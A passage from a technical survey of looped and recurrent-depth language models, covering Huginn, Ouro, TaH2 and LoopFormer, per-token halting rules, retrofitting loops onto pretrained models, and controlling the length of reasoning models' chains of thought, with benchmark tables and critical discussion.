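By iteration 8, Huginn had made 97% of its total improvement on SciQ and 81% on HellaSwag, but only 22% on MMLU. Its MMLU score was no better than guessing until then, and nearly all of the gain came between iterations 8 and 16. Someone who tested it only at 4 and 8 iterations would have concluded that iterating doesn't help on MMLU. (It levelled off at 31%, so most of the questions remained out of reach however long it ran.)

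On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Huginn solved essentially none with one iteration. With 32 iterations it solved 35% or 42%, depending on how strict the scoring was about answer format. A version with averaged weights solved about 46% with 32 iterations and 47% with 64.

The developers also trained a model with the same number of weights but no repeated layers. After 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems, while Huginn solved 9% or 10%. This comparison favours Huginn, which used far more computation per token, so Huginn's later training is more informative. Between 180 and 800 billion tokens, its accuracy on hard tasks rose considerably with 32 iterations but hardly at all with one, so nearly all of the improvement depended on iterating.

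### Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, which repeats its whole stack of layers and has no separate opening or closing layers. The state after one pass is the input to the next, and the equations include no input injection. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Training scored the prediction after each of four passes and weighted these scores using a halting unit similar to PonderNet's.

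Zhu and colleagues started with eight passes. The training loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so after three trillion tokens they reduced the number to four for the remaining 4.7 trillion. They also created the larger model at that point by duplicating the 24 layers.

The next table shows accuracy after each number of passes. The Thinking versions had extra training on worked solutions and write out their reasoning before answering. OlympiadBench contains competition problems in mathematics and science.

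| Passes | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B Thinking | OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

Both models scored highest on MMLU after four passes and lost two or three points by the eighth. The larger Thinking model lost almost half of its OlympiadBench score. The drop may be larger on OlympiadBench partly because a written solution depends on thousands of predictions, while an MMLU answer depends on one. If extra passes gave each token a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that ruins the solution, 39% of 5,000-token solutions would fail.

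But the smaller Thinking model also writes long solutions, and it lost only about five points. Differences in training may explain this, though Zhu and colleagues did not test it. They describe passes five to eight as extrapolation, but the smaller model had run eight passes for its first three trillion training tokens. The larger model's 48 layers never ran more than four times in training, so eight passes put its text through 384 layers, twice the previous maximum.

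Ouro's main result is that its models match others with two to three times as many weights. On a collection of reasoning tasks, the 1.4-billion-weight model scored 71.0%, the same as Qwen3-4B, a conventional model with four billion weights. It scored lower on MMLU (67% compared with 73%). Four passes through 1.4 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, so the model needs less memory for its weights but no less computation.

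*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) also interprets Ouro's results as accuracy gained through extra computation. After further reinforcement learning, the larger Thinking model scored 26.7% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 3.3% for Qwen3-4B after similar training. Zhu and colleagues had found the two models almost level on the 2025 competition, at 50.3% and 51.3%. The size of Ouro's advantage evidently depends a lot on training and testing methods.

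### Random and fixed iteration counts

Huginn's accuracy levels off when it runs for more iterations, while Ouro's declines. The obvious explanation is that Huginn's training varied the number of iterations, whereas Ouro's later training never required it to keep an answer beyond the fourth pass. Varying the number of iterations also helped the small networks of Zhou and colleagues retain their answers.

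Comparing the two models doesn't prove this, because they also differ in input injection, starting state, size and data. Input injection alone made a large difference in Bansal and colleagues' maze networks. Huginn's training also included occasional very long runs, so its steady accuracy at 64 iterations may not be extrapolation.

Ouro's decline seems gradual, at least on short answers. Zhu and colleagues had the smaller model judge after each pass whether the questions in each of 1,000 pairs were equivalent. The second and fourth passes agreed on only 361 pairs, so the model reversed most of its judgements. From the fourth pass onward, successive passes agreed almost every time, but small changes can still add up to a loss of a few points of accuracy over four passes.

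### Harmful responses at different depths

Zhu and colleagues also measured how the number of passes affects responses to harmful requests. They used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests in 11 prohibited categories. The language model GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

The Ouro paper's chart shows both model sizes giving less harmful responses as passes increase from one to eight, even over passes five to eight, where accuracy on other tests declines. After four passes, the smaller Thinking model gave three harmful responses out of 330 (0.9%) and the larger gave one (0.3%), too few to rank the two models. Qwen3-4B's Thinking version also scored 0.9%.

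To look for a reason, the researchers gave the smaller model 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to", and reduced its state at the end of each question to two dimensions. With more passes, the two groups moved further apart, and most of the questions that led to unsafe responses lay near the boundary between them. More passes may therefore help the model recognise a harmful request.

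The model might look safer at passes five to eight only because it is losing ability, since a muddled response is rarely harmful. Counting how often it refuses harmless requests, or answers them badly, would help to distinguish this from a real gain in safety. The base models' responses were also limited to 128 tokens, and a single judge scored them.

The result for one to four passes matters more in practice, since anyone who wants to save computation will run fewer passes. If harmfulness does fall over that range, a safety test at four passes would make the model look safer than it is at one or two.

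### What one iteration is worth

Neither model shows whether repeating layers is better than having more of them. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small language models to find out. Every model computed 20 layers per token. Two opening and two closing layers ran once, and the 16 layers' worth of computation between them came from 16 different layers, or from 8 layers run twice, 4 run four times, or 2 run eight times. They then fitted a formula for the prediction error L on new text:

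L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

N_once is the number of weights in the layers that run once, N_rec the number in the repeated block, r the number of iterations, and D the amount of training text. The other letters are fitted constants. The important one is φ: if it were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra iterations would add nothing.

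The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four iterations are therefore worth

4^0.46 ≈ 1.89

different blocks, and between about 1.8 and 2.1 over the whole interval, for the computation of four. Two iterations are worth 1.38 blocks and eight are worth 2.60. So the second iteration adds 0.38 of a block, the third and fourth add about 0.26 each, and the next four about 0.18 each.

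The four-iteration model has eight distinct layers and runs four of them four times. It performs roughly like a model with 4 + 4 × 1.89 ≈ 11.6 layers but takes as much compute to run as one with 20. In Schwethelm and colleagues' example, a looped model with 410 million weights does as well as an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar result in smaller experiments. They compared looped models with models of the same depth in which every layer had its own weights, and the looped models had lower average benchmark scores. When the looped model had about 1.3 billion weights, it scored 1.7 points lower with two passes and 2.5 points lower with four.

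The exponent φ depends on the training method. When Schwethelm and colleagues backpropagated through only the later half of the iterations, a shortcut similar to Huginn's, φ fell to 0.38, which makes four iterations worth 1.69 blocks. The prediction error still improved, because this training used less compute and the model could therefore train on more text. When they instead passed several parallel copies of the state between iterations and mixed them with learned weights, φ rose to 0.65, which makes four iterations worth about 2.5 blocks.

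The formula applies to models that run as many iterations in use as in training. Since r^0.46 always grows with r, the formula can't describe overthinking and can't be used to predict Ouro's accuracy after eight passes.

In *Parcae: Scaling Laws for Stable Looped Language Models* (2026), Hayden Prairie and colleagues fix the number of weights and look for the best number of iterations. This suits a device with little memory, where the alternative to running a block four times is running it once. Looping then looks attractive, because four iterations are worth 1.89 blocks. If computation is fixed instead, the alternative is four different blocks, which perform better than looping. The paper's emphasis on stability is understandable, since Ouro's training became unstable at eight passes.

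Each iteration also delays the next token, and standard software stores a separate set of attention data for every iteration, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. Ouro can avoid most of this extra storage. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the last pass's data while the model wrote its answer, accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 78.9%. Keeping only the first pass's data reduced it to 18.7%.

### Reasoning and memorised facts

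Average prediction error might hide a benefit for reasoning. Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues reported in 2025 that looped models do worse than ordinary models on memorised knowledge when both use the same computation, but match or beat them on reasoning. They also found that accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling adds a similar number of points. This rule comes from comparing models trained at different depths, and it doesn't fit a single model that runs for longer. Ouro's smaller model, for example, gained 19 points on MMLU from the first doubling and 7 from the second.

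Zhu and colleagues tested directly whether repeating layers affects knowledge and reasoning differently. They trained small models to memorise invented biographies, and models with and without repetition stored the same amount, about two bits per weight. In another task, models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a model with three layers repeated four times was right 92.2% of the time. A model with twelve separate layers, which uses the same amount of computation, was right 34.8% of the time, and one with six layers repeated twice did about the same (35.1%). Each figure is the best of three training runs, so the results may overstate the accuracy of some designs more than others.

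Results on ordinary exam questions are less clear. Zhu and colleagues point out that using four passes instead of one raised Ouro's accuracy from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics but only from 36% to 39% in general facts. In the same breakdown, however, accuracy rose from 39% to 80% in government and politics, which surely depends heavily on memory, and only from 27% to 36% in abstract algebra. One pass is also a poor substitute for a model without repetition, because Ouro was trained to finish its computation in four.

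Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between their models on mathematics and reasoning tasks, even in runs with about 20 times their usual maximum compute budget. Their models may have been too small to show one. For now, the evidence that repeating layers especially helps reasoning comes mostly from artificial tasks.

### Adding iterations to a finished model

Training a looped model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have tried to convert existing models. Sean McLeish and colleagues (2025) did this with further training, in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and ran a few middle layers more than once.

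Plain repetition usually made the models worse. A transformer layer adds an update to its input, and the later layers have learned to expect the result of one set of updates. Chen and colleagues therefore take K smaller steps:

x ← x + (1/K) · (g(x) − x)

where g(x) is the output of the chosen layers. FPRM damped its updates with the same formula, but it ran until the state settled, whereas here the number of steps is fixed so that the total movement stays about the same.

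Suppose the state is 10 and the layers add 30% to it. One normal pass gives 13, and plain repetition gives 16.9. Two half-steps give 11.5 and then 13.2. With more and smaller steps, the result approaches about 13.5, which is what continuous growth at this rate would give. Chen and colleagues argue that a normal pass is a rough approximation to this limit and that smaller steps improve it. It isn't obvious why that should help, since the later layers were trained on 13, not 13.5. In their demonstration on a tiny network, two damped steps gave an error of 0.36, compared with 2.88 for plain repetition and 0.015 for the unmodified network. Their main method also mixes in some of the normal output, which keeps the state closer to the inputs the later layers were trained on.

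On real models, the gains were small. The largest that Chen and colleagues highlight is 2.64 percentage points, for a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, they highlight a gain of 1.14 points on a test of everyday knowledge. The choice of layers mattered. In a 1.7-billion-weight model, repeating four middle layers raised average accuracy over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, but repeating six lowered it by 0.82 and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7.

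Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. When Chen and colleagues repeated several layers of these models as a group, the choice of subnetworks shifted between iterations. Repeating each layer before moving to the next usually worked better.

Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes an informal October 2026 test on two larger models, neither of which improved. One was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights. On all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, every looped setting scored 0.15 to 0.59 points lower than the original. On a subset of 2,000 questions, plain repetition lowered the score by 1.95 points and damped steps lowered it by 0.60, so Chen and colleagues were right that damping does less harm.

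The other was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion weights, of which each token uses about six billion. The best of 34 settings gained 0.7 points on 1,000 questions, then lost 0.2 points on 2,000 new ones. Flash-Next often begins its reply with a word instead of a letter. Looping made every answer letter more likely, right or wrong, so at one stage the correct answer's probability seemed to be rising. In the most extreme case, the letters' combined probability rose by 7.75 percentage points, while the correct letter's share of that total grew by only 0.15 points.

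The test was informal but careful. Digisensus checked that the modified software matched the original when looping had no effect, and compared each setting on the same questions. The 27-billion-weight model was tested on enough questions to make a gain like the 2.64 points very unlikely in the settings tried. The evidence on Flash-Next is weaker. Its two best settings gained 0.3 and 0.1 points on 3,000 questions, and the reported p-values are consistent with a true gain of about one point, roughly what Chen and colleagues found for their 30-billion-weight model.

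Both models also contain many layers that keep a running memory of the text, a kind that Chen and colleagues had not tested. Digisensus had to restore this memory before every extra pass. The scoring used only the first letter of the reply, with written reasoning switched off, so the test can't rule out a benefit on problems that need many steps.

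## Choosing the number of iterations for each token

Huginn and Ouro usually run the same number of iterations for every token, even one that is obvious from the text before it. You, Fu and colleagues tested which tokens benefit from more iterations in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026). They converted a small pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, into two looped models. The Ouro-style version ran all its layers twice, and the Huginn-style version ran its middle layers three times. For each token of held-out text, they compared the prediction loss after the first and last iterations. This loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

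| Model | Loss rises | Loss changes by at most 0.001 | Loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-style | 21.7% | 52.3% | 26.0% |
| Huginn-style | 15.9% | 33.5% | 50.6% |

A change of 0.001 in the loss means that p changes by about a thousandth of its value. So the second iteration of the Ouro-style model noticeably helped only about a quarter of the tokens and harmed almost as many. A good stopping rule could therefore save computation and improve predictions too. (The released Huginn and Ouro learned to iterate during their original training, so their shares may well differ.)

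These figures leave out any benefit to later tokens, which attend to the current token's state. An iteration that doesn't improve the current token's prediction might still improve a later prediction.

### Waiting for the prediction to settle

Huginn's convergence rule needs no training. If p(t) is the distribution over the next token after iteration t, the rule stops when

KL(p(t), p(t−1)) < τ

Every test adds computation because it needs a full prediction. Huginn has to run its two closing layers and then compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. In You and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight model, the vocabulary step alone takes 22% as much computation as a pass through all 28 layers.

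The rule can also stop while a prediction is slowly improving. Suppose only two words are possible, and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.40 to 0.41 from one iteration to the next. The KL divergence is about 0.0002, below Huginn's threshold of 0.0005, so the run ends while the wrong word is still more likely. If the probability had kept rising at the same rate, the correct word would have become the more likely one ten iterations later.

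Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, looked for a cheaper test that uses only the state. Let Δ(t) = h(t+1) − h(t) be the step that one iteration takes. The simplest test stops when the step is short, |Δ(t)| < τ. Their second-order test stops when the step has nearly stopped changing,

|Δ(t) − Δ(t−1)| < τ

twice in a row. They chose it after watching the states of a 12-layer model that repeated some of its layers. The steps shrank quickly over the first five to ten iterations, but each still pointed in a rather different direction from the last, at an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees.

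With the second-order test, raising the threshold τ from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, and the predictions stayed about equally good. The KL test also preserved quality but was slower. The step-size test was fast, but the predictions became much worse at the highest threshold.

Some of this steadiness may come from the second-order test being stricter. When two steps are 60 degrees apart and equal in length, the difference between them is as long as each step. If the steps are shrinking at that angle, the difference is longer than the latest step. With the same τ, the second-order test will then usually stop later. But it can also stop too early. If the state moves by the same step at every iteration, the difference is zero and the test ends the run, however far the state still has to go. For a few tokens, Huginn's states drift steadily in this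 way. The evidence for the test comes from one small model.

### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro instead learns when to stop. After iteration m, its exit gate computes a probability of stopping, λ(m) = σ(w · h(m)). The gate adds only about 2,000 weights in You and colleagues' version. As in PonderNet, these values give a probability q(m) for each possible stopping point, and the last one gets the remaining probability. The first training stage trains the gate and the rest of the model together, with a loss like PonderNet's that includes a KL term to keep q close to a prior. If the prior gives all four stopping points the same probability, the KL term equals ln 4 − H(q), where H is the entropy. It is 0 when q is spread evenly and 1.39 when one stopping point has all the probability, so it discourages the gate from always choosing the same one. This may not be enough, since the gate in You and colleagues'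 conversion learned to stop every token after the first iteration, and they removed the gate from the first stage as a result.

In the second stage, only the gate's weights change. Training measures how much the next iteration improves the prediction, counting any worsening as zero:

I = max(0, loss(m) − loss(m+1))

target for continuing = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, and no improvement gives 0.44. The target is also 0.44 if the next iteration would make the token's prediction worse, because the formula treats harm the same as no change.

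To use the gate, You and colleagues stopped each token once the total probability of having exited reached 0.5. This rule can stop a token even if the gate's exit probability, λ, is below 0.5 at every iteration. For example, if λ is 0.3 after each of the first two iterations, the total is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and the token stops.

The gate made the Ouro-style model more efficient, but on AIME problems, with up to 16,000 tokens of written reasoning, the original model without loops was still more accurate at any given amount of computation.

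### How stopping one token affects later ones

You et al. attribute part of this shortfall to a mismatch between training and use. Ouro runs every iteration for every token during training, and the gate starts stopping some tokens early only afterwards.

Stopping a token early doesn't necessarily make its own prediction much worse, because training scored the prediction after each iteration. The larger problem is probably the effect on later tokens through attention. At every iteration, a token produces keys and values, which are numbers that later tokens use to get information from it. In training, a token on its second iteration always uses second-iteration keys and values from all the tokens before it. If one of those tokens stopped after its first iteration, the software has to reuse its first-iteration keys and values. The later token then computes its state from a combination that never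 occurred in training, and the result affects the tokens after it.

Two earlier experiments suggest how serious this can be. Zhou and colleagues' finite-state-machine networks failed when the researchers froze states too soon, and Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K collapsed when the model kept only the attention data from its first pass.

Training a network with tokens that stop early should help. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) trains a family of models called ANIRA this way. During training, each token has a randomly drawn stopping point, after which its state stays frozen. Later tokens that run for more iterations use the keys and values from the frozen token's last iteration. An existing looped model given this training lost at most 2.6 percentage points on school-level mathematics compared with running all eight iterations.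 A network can therefore learn to work with frozen states, which Zhou and colleagues had not tested.

### TaH2

TaH2, You et al.'s own model, also uses the same stopping rule in training as in use. It repeats all its layers and has input injection. After each iteration, a small network called the decider takes the token's embedding (its initial vector), the current state and the 2,048 highest next-token probabilities, and outputs a probability of continuing, g(m). The token stops the first time g(m) falls below 0.5, or at a set maximum number of iterations.

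The final prediction is a weighted average of the predictions from each iteration that ran. Suppose the continue probabilities are 0.8 after the first iteration and 0.3 after the second, so the token stops after the second. The first prediction gets a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the second gets the remaining 0.8. If the correct word has a probability of 0.1 in the first prediction and 0.6 in the second, its final probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50. The value 0.3 ends the run but doesn't affect the weights.

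The decider learns from the measured effect of another iteration:

gain(m) = loss(m) − loss(m+1)

When a token stops, training runs one more iteration to measure this gain. It ranks the positive gains in the batch and labels tokens "continue", starting with the largest gain, until the labeled tokens account for at least 99% of the total positive gain. If the positive gains are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.045 and 0.005, the first four tokens get "continue" and the fifth gets "stop". Any token whose loss would rise also gets "stop". Errors on these labels count for more when the gain is far from the cutoff.

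Giving the decider's errors different weights mattered most. With a maximum of two iterations, TaH2 averaged 15.5% on three years of AIME problems. Counting all the errors equally lowered this to 11.9%, about the same as the unlooped model's 12.0%. Labelling every positive gain "continue" lowered it to 13.6%.

On held-out text, the decider's probabilities matched the measured gains fairly well. For tokens with a continue probability near zero, a second iteration would have made no difference or made the result worse. For tokens at the 0.5 threshold, the average gain was about zero.

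But the decider learns to base its decision only on the effect of the next iteration. Once a token is labelled "stop", all its later labels are "stop" too. If a second iteration would slightly worsen a prediction and a third would greatly improve it, the decider is trained to stop after the first. The one-step rule that Hay and colleagues analysed stops too early for the same reason.

The next table gives average accuracy over ten tests of mathematics, programming, science questions and tool use. It also gives the computation per generated token, relative to the unlooped model. All the models started from the same weights and had the same further training data.

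| Model | Maximum iterations | Accuracy | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlooped | 1 | 37.7% | 1.00 |
| Ouro-style, fixed depth | 2 | 37.3% | 1.91 |
| Ouro-style, fixed depth | 4 | 36.4% | 3.75 |
| TaH2 without decider | 2 | 39.4% | 1.99 |
| TaH2 without decider | 4 | 40.3% | 3.97 |
| TaH2 | 2 | 40.6% | 1.21 |
| TaH2 | 4 | 40.9% | 1.47 |
| TaH2 | 8 | 42.5% | 2.37 |

TaH2 with up to eight iterations was 4.8 points more accurate than the unlooped model and used 2.37 times as much computation. It was 6.1 points more accurate than the four-iteration Ouro-style model and used less computation.

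TaH2 keeps much of its advantage over the Ouro-style model even without choosing the depth for each token. With two iterations for every token and no decider, it was already 2.1 points ahead, so input injection and the averaged output probably account for a good part of the gain. The full version added another 1.2 points, though it also has a different attention rule, which lets tokens see the earlier iterations of other tokens as well as the latest. The decider's clearest benefit is that it reduces compute from 1.99 to 1.21.

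Using more computation per token is also a disadvantage if an unlooped model could use the same computation to write a longer answer. You et al. tested this on AIME with up to 32,000 tokens of output. The unlooped model levelled off at 12.0%, while the two-iteration TaH2 reached 15.4% with the same computation per response. The time to finish a response rose by 30 to 34%, somewhat more than the increase in computation per token. Training also took 1.87 times the resources of the unlooped model for two iterations and 5.17 times for eight.

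Even TaH2 doesn't fully adapt when the maximum number of iterations changes after training. The model trained with a maximum of eight scored 16.2% on AIME, but only 13.4% when You and colleagues lowered its maximum to four. A model trained with a maximum of four scored 15.8% at almost the same average depth. Raising the eight-iteration model's maximum to twelve left its accuracy at 16.2% and used about 23% more iterations.

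### Bad choices or bad states?

A halting gate can do poorly because it picks the wrong iteration, or because no iteration produces a good answer. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) separated these two causes in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. They point out that in a loss like that of Ouro's first stage, q determines both when the model stops and how much each iteration's error counts in training. If the gate gives the sixth iteration a probability of 0.05, training does little to reduce that iteration's error.

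The researchers trained small looped transformers with up to six iterations on arithmetic expressions modulo 23. Some models had a gate that controlled when to stop. The others were trained with fixed weights on the errors from the six iterations, such as 0.30 for the first and 0.21 for the second. For these models, the researchers used a confidence rule that stops when the gap between the two highest scores exceeds a threshold, which they set on separate data.

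With the weights above, this simple rule reached 95% accuracy after an average of 1.38 iterations and 99% after 1.55. With a gate trained towards the same distribution, the models needed 2.80 iterations to reach 95%, and none of them reached 98%. Replacing the gate's single layer with a larger network increased the number of iterations needed for 95% to 3.58.

Popescu and colleagues then froze the finished models and trained new gates on their states. A new gate worked well on a model trained with fixed weights, so gates of this kind can learn good stopping rules, but on a model trained with a gate, a new one did no better than the original. In one pair of models, the gated model was right 75.4% of the time when its gate stopped it after an average of 1.59 iterations and 76.1% of the time when it ran all six, while its counterpart with fixed weights scored 100% after six. Stopping early therefore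 accounted for only 0.7 percentage points of the gap between the two models, and the rest came from how the gated model had been trained.

The results for the released Ouro models are less clear, since the researchers could change only the stopping rule. Across two model sizes and six tests, they compared Ouro's gate with the best of several simple confidence and convergence rules, chosen on separate data. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve cases, used fewer iterations in seven, and did better on both in three. Many of the differences in accuracy were a few tenths of a point, from single runs. The gate therefore seems about as good as a simple threshold on these tests, even though it took two training stages.

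TaH2's decider also affects how strongly training improves each iteration, because it sets the weights of the averaged prediction. It may rely largely on confidence, since it receives the highest next-token probabilities. Testing a plain confidence threshold on the same model would help check this, but You and colleagues' comparison of design choices doesn't include one.

### Depth and difficulty

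We might expect a halting unit that works as intended to give harder problems more iterations. Moosa and colleagues tested this on tasks where they could control the difficulty. One version of their model chose the number of iterations for each token before the first iteration, and another decided after every iteration whether to continue. The training loss penalised additional iterations but included no information about difficulty.

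On artificial tasks, both versions gave harder problems more iterations. Depth rose with the number of operations in an arithmetic expression and with the number of nodes in a graph that the model had to search. In the graph task, the depth chosen in advance mostly followed how many links a node had, while the depth chosen during the run also followed how far the search had progressed.

On several standard algorithms, including sorting, the models used more iterations for larger inputs, but their accuracy dropped sharply at input sizes missing from training, even when the missing size fell between two sizes in the training data. Using more iterations on larger inputs is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a general procedure.

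Moosa and colleagues tested their halting units on ordinary language by adding them to a Llama model that McLeish and colleagues had converted into a looped model. They used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems with two harder versions that add one or two clauses to each question. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of iterations per answer token in brackets.

| Questions | Always eight iterations | Depth chosen in advance | Depth chosen during the run |
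|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3% (8) | 45.7% (6.1) | 43.7% (4.1) |
| One extra clause | 23.5% (8) | 24.1% (6.0) | 23.0% (4.1) |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% (8) | 5.8% (6.0) | 5.1% (4.0) |

Accuracy fell by almost nine tenths from the easiest questions to the hardest, but the number of iterations hardly changed and, if anything, went down. At least by this measure, the network did not use more iterations on harder questions.

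That allocation isn't necessarily bad. The model failed about 94% of the hardest questions even with eight iterations, so more computation there might have been wasted. A good rule should give iterations to the tokens that benefit from them, which may not be in the hardest questions. For instance, in a single sampled mathematics answer from TaH2, the average depth was 2.46 in the verbal reasoning and 1.29 in a later passage of mostly mathematical expressions. A harder problem can also get more computation through a longer answer, which an average per token doesn't show. To judge the allocation, Moosa and colleagues would have needed to measure how much each token gained from more iterations, as You and colleagues did.

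### LoopFormer: the user sets the depth

The user can also choose one depth for a whole text. All tokens then stop at the same depth, so attention never has to mix states of different depths. But the model must still predict well at depths below its maximum. In *LoopFormer*, Jeddi, Ciccone and Taati (2026) trained a looped transformer to do this.

LoopFormer defines a run as going from time 0 to time 1. Each iteration receives the current time and the size of the next step as extra inputs. With eight iterations, each step is normally 1/8. A user who wants only four can set each step to 1/4, so the iterations start at times 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The network can then learn to make larger changes in each one when it has fewer iterations. Chen and colleagues' damped steps also depended on the number of iterations, but they applied the step size to a model that had never trained with it.

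For each batch, training runs the full number of iterations and also a random smaller number with random step sizes. The loss has three parts:

loss of the full run + 0.1 × loss of the short run + 0.1 × distance between their final states

The last part pulls the short run's final state towards that of the full run, but not the reverse.

The next table compares a three-layer LoopFormer with unlooped models that use about the same computation, and with a simpler looped model trained for early exit but without the extra inputs. It shows perplexity on a large text collection (lower is better), with average accuracy on ten language tests in brackets.

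| Iterations | LoopFormer | Simple early exit | Unlooped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.28 (44.8%) | 11.60 (42.9%) | 9.49 (45.3%) |
| 4 | 11.12 (43.7%) | 11.66 (42.6%) | 9.98 (44.9%) |
| 2 | 14.30 (40.4%) | 12.61 (41.0%) | 11.13 (42.7%) |

LoopFormer made better use of four or eight iterations than the simpler model did. The simpler model's perplexity improved by less than 1% between four and eight iterations, and its states barely changed over those later iterations. But the simpler model did better on both measures with two iterations, so the claim that LoopFormer works well at any depth does not hold at the lowest settings. The unlooped models were better throughout, but each of their rows is a separate model with two to eight times as many layers to store.

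How a user divides the time into steps also matters. Jeddi and colleagues tried every four-step division that fit the eight-step grid, and the best and worst differed in perplexity by about 1.4. The best divisions took large steps first and small steps at the end.

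## Reasoning models and the length of their written reasoning

Language models without loops can also compute for longer by writing a longer chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained, mostly with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering, and users of commercial models can often control its length. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Reasoning models use most of it to write the chain of thought.

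### Text as the state

Let s(t) be the question followed by the first t tokens of reasoning. One iteration is

next token = a random draw from the model's distribution, given s(t)

s(t+1) = s(t) with the next token added at the end

The weights are the same at every iteration. The question stays at the start of the text, so the model can use it at every iteration, as with input injection. The software can get a readout after any token by ending the reasoning and having the model write its answer. The text is the complete state, because the software could recompute the keys and values of earlier tokens from it and normally stores them only to save time.

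The comparison with recurrent networks is imperfect because a reasoning model draws each token at random. Two runs on the same question can diverge early and reach different answers, so one run is only a sample of what the model would answer at that length.

A chain of thought also keeps getting longer, whereas a looped network overwrites its state and can return to one it has already visited. Strictly speaking, a chain of thought therefore has no fixed points or limit cycles, though a model can get stuck repeating the same sentences. The model can also abandon a right answer that is still in the text. The text has to stop growing when it fills the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. Software for long tasks gets around this limit by compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier text and the summary replaces it. The state can then lose information,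 much as a looped network's can.

The last difference is that people can read the text, which matters a great deal for oversight.

### Setting the length

The coarsest way to control reasoning length is a switch or an effort setting. LG's EXAONE 4.0 models have a chat mode and a reasoning mode, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). OpenAI's o-series models offer low, medium and high effort, and Claude models accept a maximum number of reasoning tokens. Within such a setting, the model's output still determines when the reasoning stops.

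In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) control when a reasoning model stops thinking, using a method they call budget forcing. The model normally writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts this marker itself, and the model has to answer based on the reasoning so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues from there. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

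They applied this to a model with 32 billion weights, which they had further trained on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Forced continuation raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions at doctoral level, blocking the marker twice and adding "Wait" raised accuracy from 57.6% to 59.6%. Blocking it twice without adding a word lowered accuracy to 55.1%, so the gain evidently did not come from the extra tokens alone.

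Asking for a length in the prompt worked badly. When the prompt stated a token limit, the model kept to it in only two of five evaluation runs, because it couldn't count its tokens reliably. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote longer steps when it had fewer of them, so the total length hardly changed.

The software can also use a confidence rule. It interrupts the reasoning at intervals, makes the model give a provisional answer, and stops once the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. Each check requires the model to generate extra tokens.

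Forced continuation stopped helping fairly soon. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker two, four and six times, and accuracy had levelled off by the sixth. Blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy rising with the length of the reasoning, then falling as the output turns repetitive. It also cites earlier work in which a model overthought in the same sense as the maze networks, reaching the right answer and then abandoning it for a longer, wrong line of reasoning.

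### Why long answers look worse than they are

*Thinking Long, but Short* also reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average. Models write longer reasoning for hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so length and error would be correlated even if every extra token helped. The finding therefore doesn't mean that shortening an answer would make it more accurate.

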